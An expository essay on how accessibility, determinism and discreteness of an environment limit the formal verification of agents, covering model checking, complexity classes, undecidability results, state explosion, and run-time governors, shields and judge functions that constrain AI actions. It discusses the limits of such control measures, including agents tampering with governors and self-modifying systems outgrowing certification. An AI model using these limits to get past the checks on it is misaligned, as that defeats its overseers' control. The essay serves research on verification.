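# How Accessibility, Determinism and Discreteness of the Environment Limit the Verification of Agent Behaviour

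## What are the environment properties, and what does it mean to verify an agent?

Agent verification means showing that an artificial agent behaves as its specification requires. In the textbook sense, an agent is anything that perceives an environment through sensors and acts on it, so the word covers a thermostat, a chess program, a robotic taxi and an assistant built on a language model. How much a checker can show about an agent depends heavily on its environment. A chess program can see the whole board, every move has a fixed result, and the rules allow a limited number of moves each turn. None of this is true of a robotic taxi. A checker can, in principle, work through everything that might happen in a chess game, but for the taxi it may have to settle for a probability, an intentional overestimate of where the car could end up, or a sample of test drives.

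*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, sets out the vocabulary for these differences. A percept is what the agent's sensors deliver at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in response. Since the agent's behaviour depends only on what it has perceived so far, a table with one row for each possible sequence of percepts describes the agent completely. Russell and Norvig call this table a mapping; the usual word now is policy. They point out that, in principle, anyone could recover the policy by giving the agent every percept sequence and recording its responses. But the list is infinite unless the sequences have a maximum length, and an agent that randomises needs several trials on each sequence.

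A specification, by contrast, can be very short. In Russell and Norvig's example, a calculator's square-root key, given a positive number x, should display a positive z whose square equals x to about 15 decimal places. This specification covers every input, and a mathematician can show that Newton's method meets it without tabulating any roots.

### Accessible, deterministic, discrete

Russell and Norvig call an environment accessible if the agent's sensors give it the complete state of the environment, and "effectively accessible" if the sensors pick up everything relevant to the choice of action. An environment is deterministic if its current state and the actions of the agents completely fix its next state. It is discrete if there are "a limited number of distinct, clearly defined percepts and actions". They also define episodic environments, where the agent's actions in one episode do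 not affect later ones, and static environments, which do not change while the agent deliberates.

They then sorted some familiar tasks:

| Environment | Accessible | Deterministic | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess without a clock | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poker | No | No | Yes |
| Interactive English tutor | No | No | Yes |
| Image-analysis system | Yes | Yes | No |
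| Taxi driving | No | No | No |

An environment can have one of these properties without the others. Backgammon is accessible but not deterministic, because players see the whole board but roll dice. The image-analysis system's environment is accessible and deterministic, but its inputs vary continuously. The English tutor, a program that exchanges typed words with a student, is the closest entry in the 1995 table to a chatbot. Its environment counts as discrete even though the program cannot observe what the student is thinking or predict the next answer.

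The 1995 definition of "discrete" counts percepts and actions but not states. For example, a machine might have two buttons, one that adds 1 to a hidden counter and one that switches the machine off, and a single lamp for the agent to watch. With two actions and two percepts, the machine is discrete under this definition, but it has infinitely many states because the counter has no largest value.

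The properties also depend on how the environment is described and from which agent's point of view. Russell and Norvig give the example of poker, which is deterministic for an agent that can keep track of the order of the deck and nondeterministic for one that cannot. Chess counts as deterministic because the definition takes every agent's moves as given, including the opponent's. However, someone who wants to verify White alone does not know which moves Black will make. Each move by White can lead to as many positions as Black has replies, so the model has to be nondeterministic. Russell and Norvig concede in a footnote that even taxi driving is discrete at a fine enough grain, because a digital camera delivers a finite grid of pixels, but they add that no sensible agent program would work at that level.

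Poker also shows that an environment the agent cannot fully see may look nondeterministic to it even when nothing random is happening. Russell and Norvig's taxi driver cannot see the next lane without checking the mirror, so the percept is the same whether or not a car is there, but the same lane change ends badly if there is one. Poole and Mackworth go further in their textbook chapter *Agent Design Space*, saying that the distinction between deterministic and stochastic "only makes sense when the world is fully observable". That seems too strict for verification, where the verifier may know more than the agent does. A verifier can describe a shuffled deck as a deterministic game with many possible starting states or as a nondeterministic game in which each card turns up unpredictably, but must check every possible order of the cards in both cases.

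A proof about an agent is always about a model, and the modeller chooses how much of the world to make finite, so whether the world is really deterministic or discrete hardly matters for verification. Russell and Norvig call the question of determinism moot for most real situations and recommend treating them as nondeterministic. Poole and Mackworth left the discrete/continuous contrast out of their scheme in *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents* because they considered both options simplifying assumptions.

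Later editions of *Artificial Intelligence* use different terms. In the fourth, Russell and Norvig call accessible environments "fully observable", inaccessible ones "partially observable", and nonepisodic ones "sequential". They also distinguish nondeterministic models, which list the possible results without probabilities, from stochastic models, which attach probabilities to them. Many writers still use the two terms interchangeably. Russell and Norvig apply discreteness to the state of the environment and the handling of time as well as to percepts and actions, which would rule out a machine that runs in continuous time even if it allowed only a few actions. Finally, they separate known from unknown environments, according to whether the agent or its designer knows the rules. Verification in a model requires someone to supply those rules, or at least an assumption about them.

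### The formal model

Theoretical work on agents mostly uses a compact model that Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides, lay out step by step. The environment has a finite set of states $E$, one of which, $e_0$, is the initial state. The agent has a set of actions $Ac$, which is also finite in the versions that complexity theorists study. A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions:

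$$e_0 \xrightarrow{\alpha_0} e_1 \xrightarrow{\alpha_1} e_2 \xrightarrow{\alpha_2} \cdots$$

Write $\mathcal{R}^{Ac}$ for the finite runs that end with an action and $\mathcal{R}^{E}$ for those that end with a state. Two functions then do all the work:

$$\tau : \mathcal{R}^{Ac} \to 2^{E} \qquad\qquad Ag : \mathcal{R}^{E} \to Ac$$

The first function, the state transformer $\tau$, describes the environment. It takes the run up to and including the agent's latest action and returns the set of possible next states ($2^E$ is the collection of all subsets of $E$). If the set is empty, the run is over. The second function is the agent, which takes the run so far and returns an action. Together, the two functions generate the agent's runs in that environment. The agent picks $\alpha_0 = Ag(e_0)$, the next state may be any member of $\tau(e_0 \xrightarrow{\alpha_0})$, the agent picks again, and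 so on. Wooldridge and colleagues write $\mathcal{R}(Ag, Env)$ for the set of all runs that can arise this way.

The environment is deterministic when $\tau$ never returns more than one state. The model assumes discreteness in a stronger form than the 1995 definition, since it also requires the number of states to be finite. It initially assumes accessibility too, because the agent's input contains the actual states. To drop that assumption, Wooldridge and colleagues add a function *see* that maps each state to a percept, and let the agent act on percepts and its own memory. The agent can't distinguish two states with the same percept by perception alone, but it may be able to do so using its memory.

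The input to $\tau$ is the whole run, so the same action in the same state may have different results depending on what happened earlier. Environments where this happens are history-dependent. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) gives a six-state example in which the agent may never perform the same action twice. An agent that has already used action $\alpha_2$ when it reaches state $e_2$ cannot use it again to move to $e_3$, while an agent that reaches $e_2$ by another route might. If $\tau$ depends only on the latest state and action, the environment is history-independent. Markov decision processes have this form, with probabilities added.

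Agents differ in the same way. A reactive agent, such as a thermostat, chooses its action based on the current state alone, and Laurence and colleagues calculate that $|E| \log |Ac|$ bits suffice to write down its action for each state. An agent with perfect recall may respond differently to every run, and its program can be exponentially long in the number of state-action pairs. This length matters because a verifier needs the agent in some written form before checking it.

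### Reaching good states and avoiding bad ones

Most of the formal literature focuses on two kinds of task. In an achievement task, there is a set $G$ of goal states, and the agent succeeds if every run passes through at least one of them. In a maintenance task, there is a set $B$ of bad states, and the agent succeeds if no run ever enters one. In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart gives searching for data on the internet as an example of achievement, because the search should soon find out whether the data exist. His maintenance example is a web crawler that should never access data above its security clearance.

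Achievement and maintenance tasks differ in what counts as evidence of failure. A single finite run that ends in a bad state permanently refutes a maintenance claim, but a run that has not yet reached the goal does not refute an achievement claim unless the task has a deadline. Stewart therefore limits the number of actions in achievement problems and allows much longer runs for maintenance problems.

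Both definitions require success on every run. Wooldridge and colleagues admit that this is "a bit pessimistic" and also offer a more optimistic standard, which requires only one successful run. A third option is to add up the probabilities of the successful runs. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, an agent has only one run, so the pessimistic and optimistic standards agree and the probability of success is either 0 or 1.

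### Three different questions about an agent

People who say a system "can be verified" may have any of three questions in mind. A toy environment from Wooldridge and colleagues' slides shows how they differ. From the initial state $e_0$, action $\alpha_0$ leads to $e_1$ or $e_2$, and action $\alpha_1$ leads to $e_3$, $e_4$ or $e_5$. The run then ends, so there are five possible runs and two possible agents, $Ag_1$, which picks $\alpha_0$, and $Ag_2$, which picks $\alpha_1$. We can then call some of the states bad and ask whether the agent avoids them.

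| Question | In symbols | If $e_3$ is bad | If $e_1$ and $e_3$ are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this given agent, $Ag_1$, satisfy the property? | every run of $Ag_1$ is good | Yes | No |
| Does every possible agent satisfy it? | $\forall Ag\ \forall r$: $r$ is good | No | No |
| Does some agent satisfy it? | $\exists Ag\ \forall r$: $r$ is good | Yes | No |

Verification proper concerns a given agent. Wooldridge and Dunne (2001) study this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, and Saribatur (2016) likewise states in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action* that the aim is to verify policies that people have designed rather than synthesise new ones.

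A property that holds for every possible agent is a property of the environment. If the only bad state were some $e_6$ that no action leads to, both agents would pass, and there would be no need to analyse their policies. This is useful when a policy is too complicated to analyse, but the property must hold even under the worst behaviour the environment permits.

The design problem is to determine whether a suitable agent exists. Laurence and colleagues study it, as does Stewart, who describes it as a game in which the agent tries to achieve or maintain something and the environment is its opponent. A suitable agent exists if the agent has a winning strategy, but this doesn't show that an agent somebody has already built is suitable. Nor does a proof that designing an agent is computationally hard establish how hard it is to check a finished one. Checking may be easier, just as it is easier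 to check a completed crossword than to solve it.

In the same toy environment, the agent that performs best can also fail verification. Wooldridge and colleagues give each run a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and the run into $e_3$ gets 70, far more than any other. $Ag_2$ reaches $e_3$ with probability 0.1, and its expected utility is 15.8, against 9.8 for $Ag_1$, so $Ag_2$ is the optimal agent by this measure. If $e_3$ is also the forbidden state, $Ag_2$ fails the check.

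### Verification, validation and testing

Verification checks the agent against a specification. Validation checks whether the specification captures what people want and whether the accompanying model of the environment captures how the world works. Wikipedia's *Agent verification* draws this contrast but notes that some workplaces use the two words as synonyms, and that commercial products may call the same activity "agent governance" or "agent observability".

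An example from Russell and Norvig shows why verification and validation need separate names. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner measures its success by the amount of dirt it collects. The robot could score well by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. It would correctly pass verification, because it meets the specification. Only validation could reveal that the specification is wrong, however much computing power was used for verification.

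Testing means running the agent on selected cases and observing what it does. A test can prove that the agent fails in a given case, but passing a thousand cases doesn't prove that it will pass the next one, unless those thousand were all the cases there are. Simulation has the same limit, though it makes it easier to run many cases. The Wikipedia article uses "verification" broadly enough to include both. The narrower sense, establishing a result about a stated model, is more useful here because it distinguishes results about all runs from results about only the runs that were tried. The broad sense does reflect practice, however. According to Wikipedia, low-impact deployments may get only informal checks, while high-impact ones may get a mix of formal and informal methods.

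### Model checking and its cost

Model checking is the most common formal method for agents, ahead of theorem proving, according to a 2018 review of 231 studies that Wikipedia cites. The program starts from the initial state of the combined system, agent and environment together, and adds every state that one step can lead to. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. For a maintenance task, it then checks whether any of these states is bad. If one is, the program reports the path to it as a counterexample that an engineer can replay. If none is, the property holds on every run of the model, including the endless ones, because an endless run through finitely many states only revisits states the search has already covered. For more complicated requirements, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", engineers write the property in a temporal logic, a formal language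 for statements about what happens always, eventually or next. The two standard ones are CTL, which describes the branching tree of possible futures, and LTL, which describes single runs.

How long such a search takes is a question for complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Five labels recur in the literature on agents:

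- P: an algorithm solves the problem in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- NP: every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly; for "can some run reach the goal within 50 steps?", the run itself is the proof.
- co-NP: every "no" has such a proof; for "do all runs of at most 50 steps avoid the bad states?", one bad run settles it.
- PSPACE: an algorithm solves the problem with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, though it may take exponentially long.
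- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Stewart notes that maintenance problems become undecidable when the agent must hold out indefinitely in a history-dependent environment.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. In Stewart's view, nobody can expect to solve general instances of an NP-complete problem, even fairly small ones, although special-purpose solvers handle many large practical instances well. He considers PSPACE-complete problems too hard for those solvers. This is a useful warning about the worst case but a poor guide to any particular system, because the system's structure may make it easy.

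The labels also depend on how the input is written. *On Computational Tractability for Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) summarises the standard results that model checking takes polynomial time for CTL and polynomial space for LTL. The CTL bound is polynomial in the size of a model whose states are listed explicitly. *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications* (Lomuscio and Raimondi) studies models given as a set of programs running side by side, which is how engineers normally describe a system. CTL checking is then PSPACE-complete. The logic and the system are the same, but a page of program text can describe more states than any computer could list.

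## Why does exhaustive checking need a finite set of actions?

Exhaustive checking needs a finite set of actions when the agent's choices are unknown, because the checker then has to try every action. If the agent is a known program that always responds to the same percepts in the same way, the checker only has to follow the actions the program chooses, so the action set can be infinite. A finite action set is never enough by itself, because even an agent with two actions can have infinitely many runs.

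### The search, step by step

The search behind model checking keeps two lists, one of states still waiting and one of states already seen. Pelánek, in *Fighting State Space Explosion*, writes it as a program of about ten lines. For an agent in an environment, it goes as follows:

1. Put every possible initial state on both lists.
2. Take a state off the waiting list. If it is bad, stop and report the path that led to it.
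3. Try every action in that state, and work out every state that the environment might return.
4. Put each of these states on both lists, unless it is already on the "seen" list.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the waiting list is empty.

Because step 3 tries every action, a search that ends without reporting a bad state covers every possible agent.

If a state offers infinitely many actions, step 3 never finishes for that state. The same happens if the environment has infinitely many responses to a single action, as when a sensor can return any real number. If each state has only a few successors but the search keeps finding new states, step 3 always finishes but the waiting list never empties. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, warn users of the model checker Storm about this last case. Storm's Python library builds a model by this kind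 of search, and an unbounded counter or list in the user's code could keep the search running forever, so the library stops at a preset number of states.

An endless search can still find faults. If each state has finitely many successors and the search explores nearby states first, it will eventually find any bad state that an agent can reach, but it can never show that there is none.

Exhaustive checking requires only that the number of different effects the actions can have be finite. A heater's dial may turn to any angle, which gives infinitely many actions, but if the heater's only settings are off, low and high, a checker can try one angle for each setting and miss nothing. When the effects of continuous actions don't divide so clearly into groups, a checker can attempt something similar by testing a grid of those actions.

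### A vacuum cleaner with five actions

Russell and Norvig set an exercise small enough that every possibility can be counted. A vacuum cleaner works on a two-by-two grid in which at most two squares are dirty. It starts in the upper left square, facing right, and has five actions: go forward, turn left, turn right, suck up dirt and turn off. They calculate that it can clean the floor and return home in at most nine actions: four moves, three turns and two sucks.

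Suppose we want to check one agent, which drives clockwise around the grid and sucks whenever its sensor detects dirt. Only the arrangement of the dirt can vary. The floor can be clean in one way, have one dirty square in four ways and have two in six ways. Eleven runs of at most nine actions therefore check this agent completely.

Now suppose we want to check every possible agent, and try to do it by listing them. The machine has three sensors, for bumps, dirt and being at home, each of which reads 0 or 1. That makes eight possible percepts. A table with a row for each percept sequence up to length nine has

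$$\sum_{i=1}^{9} 8^i = 153{,}391{,}688$$

rows. Russell and Norvig point out that an agent can avoid bumping into walls and keep track of when it is home, so only the dirt sensor matters. This leaves two percepts and $\sum_{i=1}^{9} 2^i = 1{,}022$ rows. But each row can contain any of the five actions, so there are $5^{1022}$ different tables, a number with 715 digits.

Almost all of this variety makes no difference to what the agent does. In its eleven runs of nine steps, an agent uses at most 99 of the 1,022 rows. Changing all the remaining rows would produce a new table, but the agent would behave as before.

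Listing runs takes much less work than listing agents. There are $5^9$ sequences of nine actions, and trying each with all eleven dirt patterns takes about 21.5 million runs. Many of these runs are still redundant, since turning left and then right leaves the machine in the same state as turning right and then left.

The search over states removes this repetition too. The machine can be in 4 positions with 4 headings, and there are 11 dirt patterns, so there are 176 states in which it is switched on. Trying five actions in each takes

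$$4 \times 4 \times 11 \times 5 = 880$$

steps. Those 880 steps cover every agent, including agents that choose at random and agents that keep going for a million moves, because none of them can do anything in a state that the search has not already tried there.

For example, the exercise deducts 1,000 points from a machine that turns itself off away from home. The search quickly finds that an agent can do this by going forward once and turning off, so the claim that no agent ever turns off away from home is false. This counterexample is not evidence against the clockwise agent, which we can still check with its own eleven runs.

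The shortcut works because the current state and action determine what can happen next. In a history-dependent environment, the modeller has to add the relevant history to the state. For example, if no action may be used twice, the state must include the set of actions already used. With five actions there are 32 such sets, so the model may have up to 32 times as many states. A rule such as "never turn left twice in a row" also needs a little extra memory.

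### Which agents does the check have to cover?

Everything in the vacuum cleaner example is finite, so it doesn't show which limits each check relies on. The table separates these limits. Every row also assumes that the environment has finitely many responses to each action and that either the runs or the number of states is bounded.

| What the check covers | Must the action set be finite? |
|---|---|
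| One known, deterministic agent | No, because it takes only one action after each history |
| One known agent that chooses at random | No, but there must be finitely many actions it might choose in each situation |
| Every agent, or an agent nobody knows | Yes, unless the checker can group the actions by their effects |
| A run-time governor that replaces forbidden actions | Yes if it has to search for a replacement, no if it has a safe default |

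A thermostat illustrates why the answer in the first row is no. It can set its heating power to any real number between 0 and 1, but its thermometer has only three possible readings. If it calculates the power from the current reading alone, it uses at most three of its infinitely many actions. A checker can run the program on each reading and follow the results, which branch only because of the environment.

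The checker loses this advantage if it doesn't have the agent's program, or if the agent will keep learning after the check. It then has to treat the agent as unknown and allow for every action in every state. A guarantee that covers every possible action is stronger, but it is true less often.

Checking one strategy can give a different answer from checking all of them, as an example from Volk and colleagues shows. They used Storm to analyse Orchard, a children's game in which players roll a die to pick fruit before a raven arrives. The players have a real choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit. Storm calculated that a player who follows the best strategy for winning has a 77% chance of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. The highest chance over all strategies is 91%. If picking all the cherries were an outcome to avoid, a check of all strategies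 would have to report 91%, even if every player intended to use the strategy with the 77% chance.

### Governors and shields

Engineers can check each action just before the agent takes it, instead of checking the agent in advance. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) describes a "deontological governor", a program that receives the history and the agent's proposed action and lets the action through only if it obeys the rules. Jilk expects such a governor to be much easier to verify than the agent, and it does not need to change when the agent learns. However, the rules must also prevent the agent from tampering with the governor.

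If the governor blocks an action, it has to replace it with a permitted one. Jilk notes in a footnote that, in the worst case, the governor can find one by testing every possible action. With a finite action set, this takes a predictable number of tests. If the actions form an infinite list, the governor will still eventually find a permitted one if one exists, but there may be no limit on how long this takes. If none exists, it will keep testing forever. If the actions are all the real numbers in some range, the governor cannot even list them. The percepts may also have to be finite, because if the rules judge an action partly by what happens next, the governor has to consider every percept that might follow.

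A known safe default makes the search unnecessary. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a judge function that checks each output of an AI system and replaces any it rejects with a dummy output it is certain to approve. The system can then have any number of possible outputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the dummy output may make the system less accurate, and that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Finding the default may be just as hard for a physical agent, because stopping is safe for a robot arm but not for a car on a motorway.

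A governor that looks only one action ahead can also intervene too late. If a car is driving fast towards a cliff, a rule against going over the edge may block nothing until every available action leads over it. A shield avoids this by calculating in advance which states are already hopeless. It starts with the set $B_0$ of bad states and repeatedly adds the states from which the agent has no safe way out:

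$$B_{k+1} = B_k \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has some possible result in } B_k \,\}$$

When the set stops growing, the shield forbids any action that might lead into it. Every state outside the set then has at least one permitted action. With finitely many states, the calculation always ends. But it has to account for every action, so, like the search, it must either go through them all or reason about them together.

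### Why a finite action set is not enough

On the two-button machine with the hidden counter, step 3 of the search never has more than two actions to try, but the search doesn't end because each press of the counting button produces a new state. To make it end, we have to limit the counter or the number of presses.

Someone who understands the machine may be able to prove the property they want without a search, but sometimes nobody knows how. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and "opens the safe", an action the rules forbid, if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program has no percepts and never chooses at random. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle lists as an open problem in November 2026. Tests of up to a million steps found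 no violation. A similar program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001.

Any computation could replace the search for a counterexample to Goldbach. For example, a program could run a second program and open the safe if the second one halts. A checker that was always right about such programs would solve the halting problem of determining whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Pérez-Acle, who credits the construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, stresses that the difficulty is one-sided. Anyone who watches long enough will see an unsafe program open the safe, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program.

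### Jilk's undecidability theorem

Jilk argues for a more general result, that no procedure can verify every agent program against any given set of rules. In his model, the agent acts, a percept arrives, and the cycle repeats. The rules are a set $G$ of good histories. He assumes that some histories are not good, so that there is something to check, and that the rules are "viable". This means that the empty history is good and that

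$$\forall (x,y) \in G\ \ \forall x' \in X\ \ \exists y' \in Y:\ (xx',\,yy') \in G$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the percepts and actions so far, $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of possible percepts and actions, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the next percept and action. An agent passes if it chooses a good action after every good history. The proof then takes four main steps:

1. An agent's policy is a function that a program computes, from histories to actions.
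2. Because the rules are viable, some policy always chooses good actions.
3. Because some histories are not good, some policy chooses a bad action.
4. Some policies therefore pass and others fail. Rice's theorem implies that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what the programs compute, no algorithm can decide which programs have it.

Step 2 has a gap, because the agent acts before the percept arrives. It needs one action that will be good whichever percept follows, but viability only guarantees a good action for each percept separately. Suppose the agent has to call a coin toss, and a history is good only if every call is correct. These rules are viable by Jilk's definition, since there is a correct call for both heads and tails. But no policy can guarantee that every call will be correct. Verification is therefore decidable after all, because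 every agent fails and a procedure that always answers "fail" is always right.

We can close this gap by putting $\exists y'$ before $\forall x'$ in the definition, or by assuming that the rules are "consequence-independent", a condition that Jilk defines but does not include in the theorem. Under such rules, the percept that follows an action does not affect whether the action was good.

The other problem is that Rice's theorem is about programs, so Step 2 must supply a good policy that a program can compute. Jilk shows only that a good action exists at each point. If the rules permit only "yes" on turn $n$ when the $n$th computer program eventually halts, and only "no" when it doesn't, there is always a good action. But no agent program can work out the right one on every turn, so every agent again fails.

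To rule out this case, we can assume a procedure for testing whether a history is good. If the rules are also consequence-independent, a program can try the actions one by one until it finds a good one. A finite action set guarantees that the program needs only finitely many tests. With these assumptions, the theorem holds for any rules that a governor could enforce, which seems to be all that Jilk needs.

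Even the repaired theorem applies only to a procedure that works for every program. Jilk says it does not rule out a manual proof about a particular agent, and gives the easy example of an agent that outputs no actions. He thinks such proofs would be very laborious for a complicated agent, because developers would need a new one each time they changed its code.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that sometimes gives no answer. Pérez-Acle's example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude version of this policy, which accepts a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9% of all safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

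Finally, Rice's theorem covers programs with unlimited memory, so it no longer applies if the agent's memory is finite. If that memory has $m$ possible contents and the environment has $s$ states, the two together can be in at most $m \times s$ situations, and the search ends once it has covered them all. This assumes that the rules need no memory of their own, but a finite amount would only multiply the total by another finite number.

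A bounded horizon has a similar effect. If runs end after $n$ steps and the environment has at most $k$ responses to each action, a known deterministic agent has at most $k^n$ runs, and a checker can simulate each one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) shows a similar divide for agents that an attacker may have modified. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary such agent will ever violate a safety requirement, but a randomised algorithm can certify safety over a finite horizon in polynomial time. Such algorithms normally have a small probability of error, so this guarantee is weaker than that of an exhaustive check.

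### Agents that always halt

Melo and colleagues call an AI program aligned if a judge function approves all its outputs, and they accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned. They propose building AI systems that always halt. A feed-forward neural network halts after a fixed amount of computation. If its input has $L$ bits, a checker can in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge function to each output.

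Melo and colleagues describe exhaustive checking as decidable but intractable, even for small inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about $10^{236}$ possible images. They also point out that putting a network inside a loop can remove the guarantee that the system halts. A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens always halts, but an agent program that keeps calling it may not. They suggest adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

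Melo and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that making it decidable whether a system halts also makes its other non-trivial properties decidable. A program could take a number $n$, run some other program for $n$ steps and give a forbidden output if the other program has halted by then. It would halt on every input, but determining whether it ever gives the forbidden output would require solving the halting problem. The neural network is checkable because it halts and also has finitely many possible inputs. For an agent, this means finitely many percepts and a limit on the length of the whole run, which the step counter would provide. Melo and colleagues do say that an agent that always halts need not be aligned.

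In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a checker can decide whether any one finite system is safe by searching it exhaustively. But he argues that an AI which modifies itself may turn into a different finite system, so we would need a guarantee that covers all finite systems. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure.

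This is correct, but "every finite structure" sets no upper limit on size. If the agent's memory is capped, it could become only finitely many systems, and the theorem no longer rules out verification. Gumbau Mezquita's objection is therefore strong against certifying an agent that can keep acquiring hardware, but much weaker against Melo and colleagues' proposal for a system with fixed inputs and a step limit.

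The time needed for checking is a more serious problem for their proposal. Pérez-Acle proves that if a program has a time limit of $T$ steps, a checker that is always right must sometimes take roughly $T$ steps itself. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker returns "safe" with enough steps left, the program opens the safe, and if it returns "unsafe", the program does nothing, so a fast answer is wrong in both cases.

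The same argument applies to limited memory. A program with $m$ bits of memory can be in $2^m$ different configurations, so if it has not opened the safe within $2^m$ steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never open it. But a checker that is always right needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some programs. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for about $2^{80}$ states, rather than the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ that one megabit of memory allows.

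Pérez-Acle also tested how common these worst cases are. Of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs, whatever their length. Random programs rarely run for long before misbehaving. A program designed to pass the test may misbehave later, and we cannot tell from the sample where real agents fall between random programs and those designed to pass.

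### State explosion and its remedies

Ordinary systems can also have far too many states to search. In another of Russell and Norvig's exercises, the room is a rectangle with sides of 8 to 15 squares, and any square may be dirty. The vacuum cleaner still has five actions, but the largest room has $2^{225}$ possible dirt patterns, 225 positions and 4 headings, which together give about $5 \times 10^{70}$ states.

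This growth is known as state explosion. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, gives its two usual sources. If $n$ processes run side by side and each has $m$ states, the whole system may have $m^n$ states. A counter with $n$ bits has $2^n$ states. According to the lecture, listing states one by one may be adequate for systems with about a million states. Computers have improved since then, but in a system like the vacuum cleaner's room, a thousand times more memory allows only about ten more squares. The lecture also describes state explosion as unavoidable in the worst case, so the remedies all depend on some regularity in the system.

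Symbolic model checking represents whole sets of states by formulas. For example, the formula "square 7 is dirty" describes half of the $2^{225}$ dirt patterns. The checker starts with a formula for the initial states, extends it to include every state reachable in one more step, and repeats this until it finds no new states. In 1987, McMillan realised that ordered binary decision diagrams could store such formulas compactly. These diagrams are networks of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. In Volk and colleagues' model of Orchard, Storm stores the 22,469 states in a diagram with 88 nodes and the 44,954 transitions in one with 946. For systems without such compact diagrams, this method may be no better than listing the states individually.

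Checkers can also merge states that behave the same way. In Orchard, the chance of winning is the same with three apples and one pear left as with one apple and three pears. Storm finds such states with a method called bisimulation minimisation, which removes 95% of the states in Volk and colleagues' example.

Partial-order reduction deals with actions whose order doesn't matter. If two robots work in separate rooms, and one cleans a square and the other turns around, the result is the same whichever goes first. Ten independent actions can occur in 3,628,800 different orders, and checking one may be enough. The checker has to make sure that the actions are independent and that the property it is checking doesn't depend on their order.

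Pelánek tested several remedies on realistic models and found much smaller savings than research papers tend to report. Partial-order reduction worked only for some models, and even for those the search needed between 5% and 90% of the original memory. No single technique reduced memory use much below 5% of the original. He advises engineers to combine many simple techniques, since their savings often multiply. If one technique halves the memory and another independently reduces it to a fifth, the search needs a tenth of the original amount. That helps when a model is ten times too large, but makes no noticeable difference when it has $5 \times 10^{70}$ states.

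Bounded model checking uses fast solvers for Boolean logic to look for counterexamples of limited length, according to *[Glean] State Explosion Problem and Formal Verification* (2021), a blogger's notes on a survey by Clarke and three co-authors. The checker writes a single large formula that is true only if some run reaches a bad state within, say, 50 steps, and gives it to the solver. Any solution describes such a run. If there is no solution, the agent is safe for 50 steps, but a bad state might still be 51 steps away. The result covers runs of every length only if someone can also show that every reachable state is at most 50 steps from the start.

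Other methods leave out states in a less controlled way. In bitstate hashing, the checker stores one bit for each state it has seen, at a position calculated from the state. This saves a lot of memory, but two states may share a position, and the checker then skips whichever it reaches later. Pelánek classes this with random walks and other partial searches, which can find errors but cannot prove there are none.

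## How do nondeterminism and chance change what can be checked?

When every action has only one possible result, a simulation can prove what an agent will do. When an action can have several results, the checker has to follow all of them, and one unsafe outcome is enough to refute a claim of safety. If the checker also knows how likely each result is, it can calculate the probability of failure, although small errors in those likelihoods can greatly change the answer.

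### When a simulation is a proof

A reactive agent always chooses the same action in the same state. In a deterministic, history-independent environment with $N$ states, it has only one possible run from each starting state. Within $N$ actions, the run returns to a state it has already visited, and then it repeats the same loop forever. Simulating $N$ actions therefore reveals every state the run will ever enter. If the agent has a memory with $m$ possible contents, the limit rises to $m \times N$ actions.

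Checking every starting state of a reactive agent takes no longer. The checker can stop each simulation when it reaches a state from an earlier simulation, because it has already computed what follows. It therefore computes each step only once, so $N$ steps cover all $N$ starting states.

In a history-dependent environment, a repeated state does not prove that the run will repeat from there. Suppose a ticket machine jams on its 10,000th ticket but returns to the state "ready" after each earlier one. A checker that stopped at the first repeated state would stop after one ticket and miss the jam. Simulation can still provide a proof if the run has a fixed length and the checker follows it to the end.

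### When runs branch

Suppose the vacuum cleaner on the two-by-two grid has a worn motor, so sucking may or may not remove the dirt. Its possible runs now form a tree, with a fork at each attempt. If every action has two possible results, there are $2^{50}$ runs of 50 actions, or about a quadrillion.

A search over states avoids most of this work, because many branches lead to the same states. The cleaner still has 176 states and 880 combinations of state and action. Only 64 of these involve sucking on a dirty square, so the worn motor raises the number of results to compute from 880 to 944.

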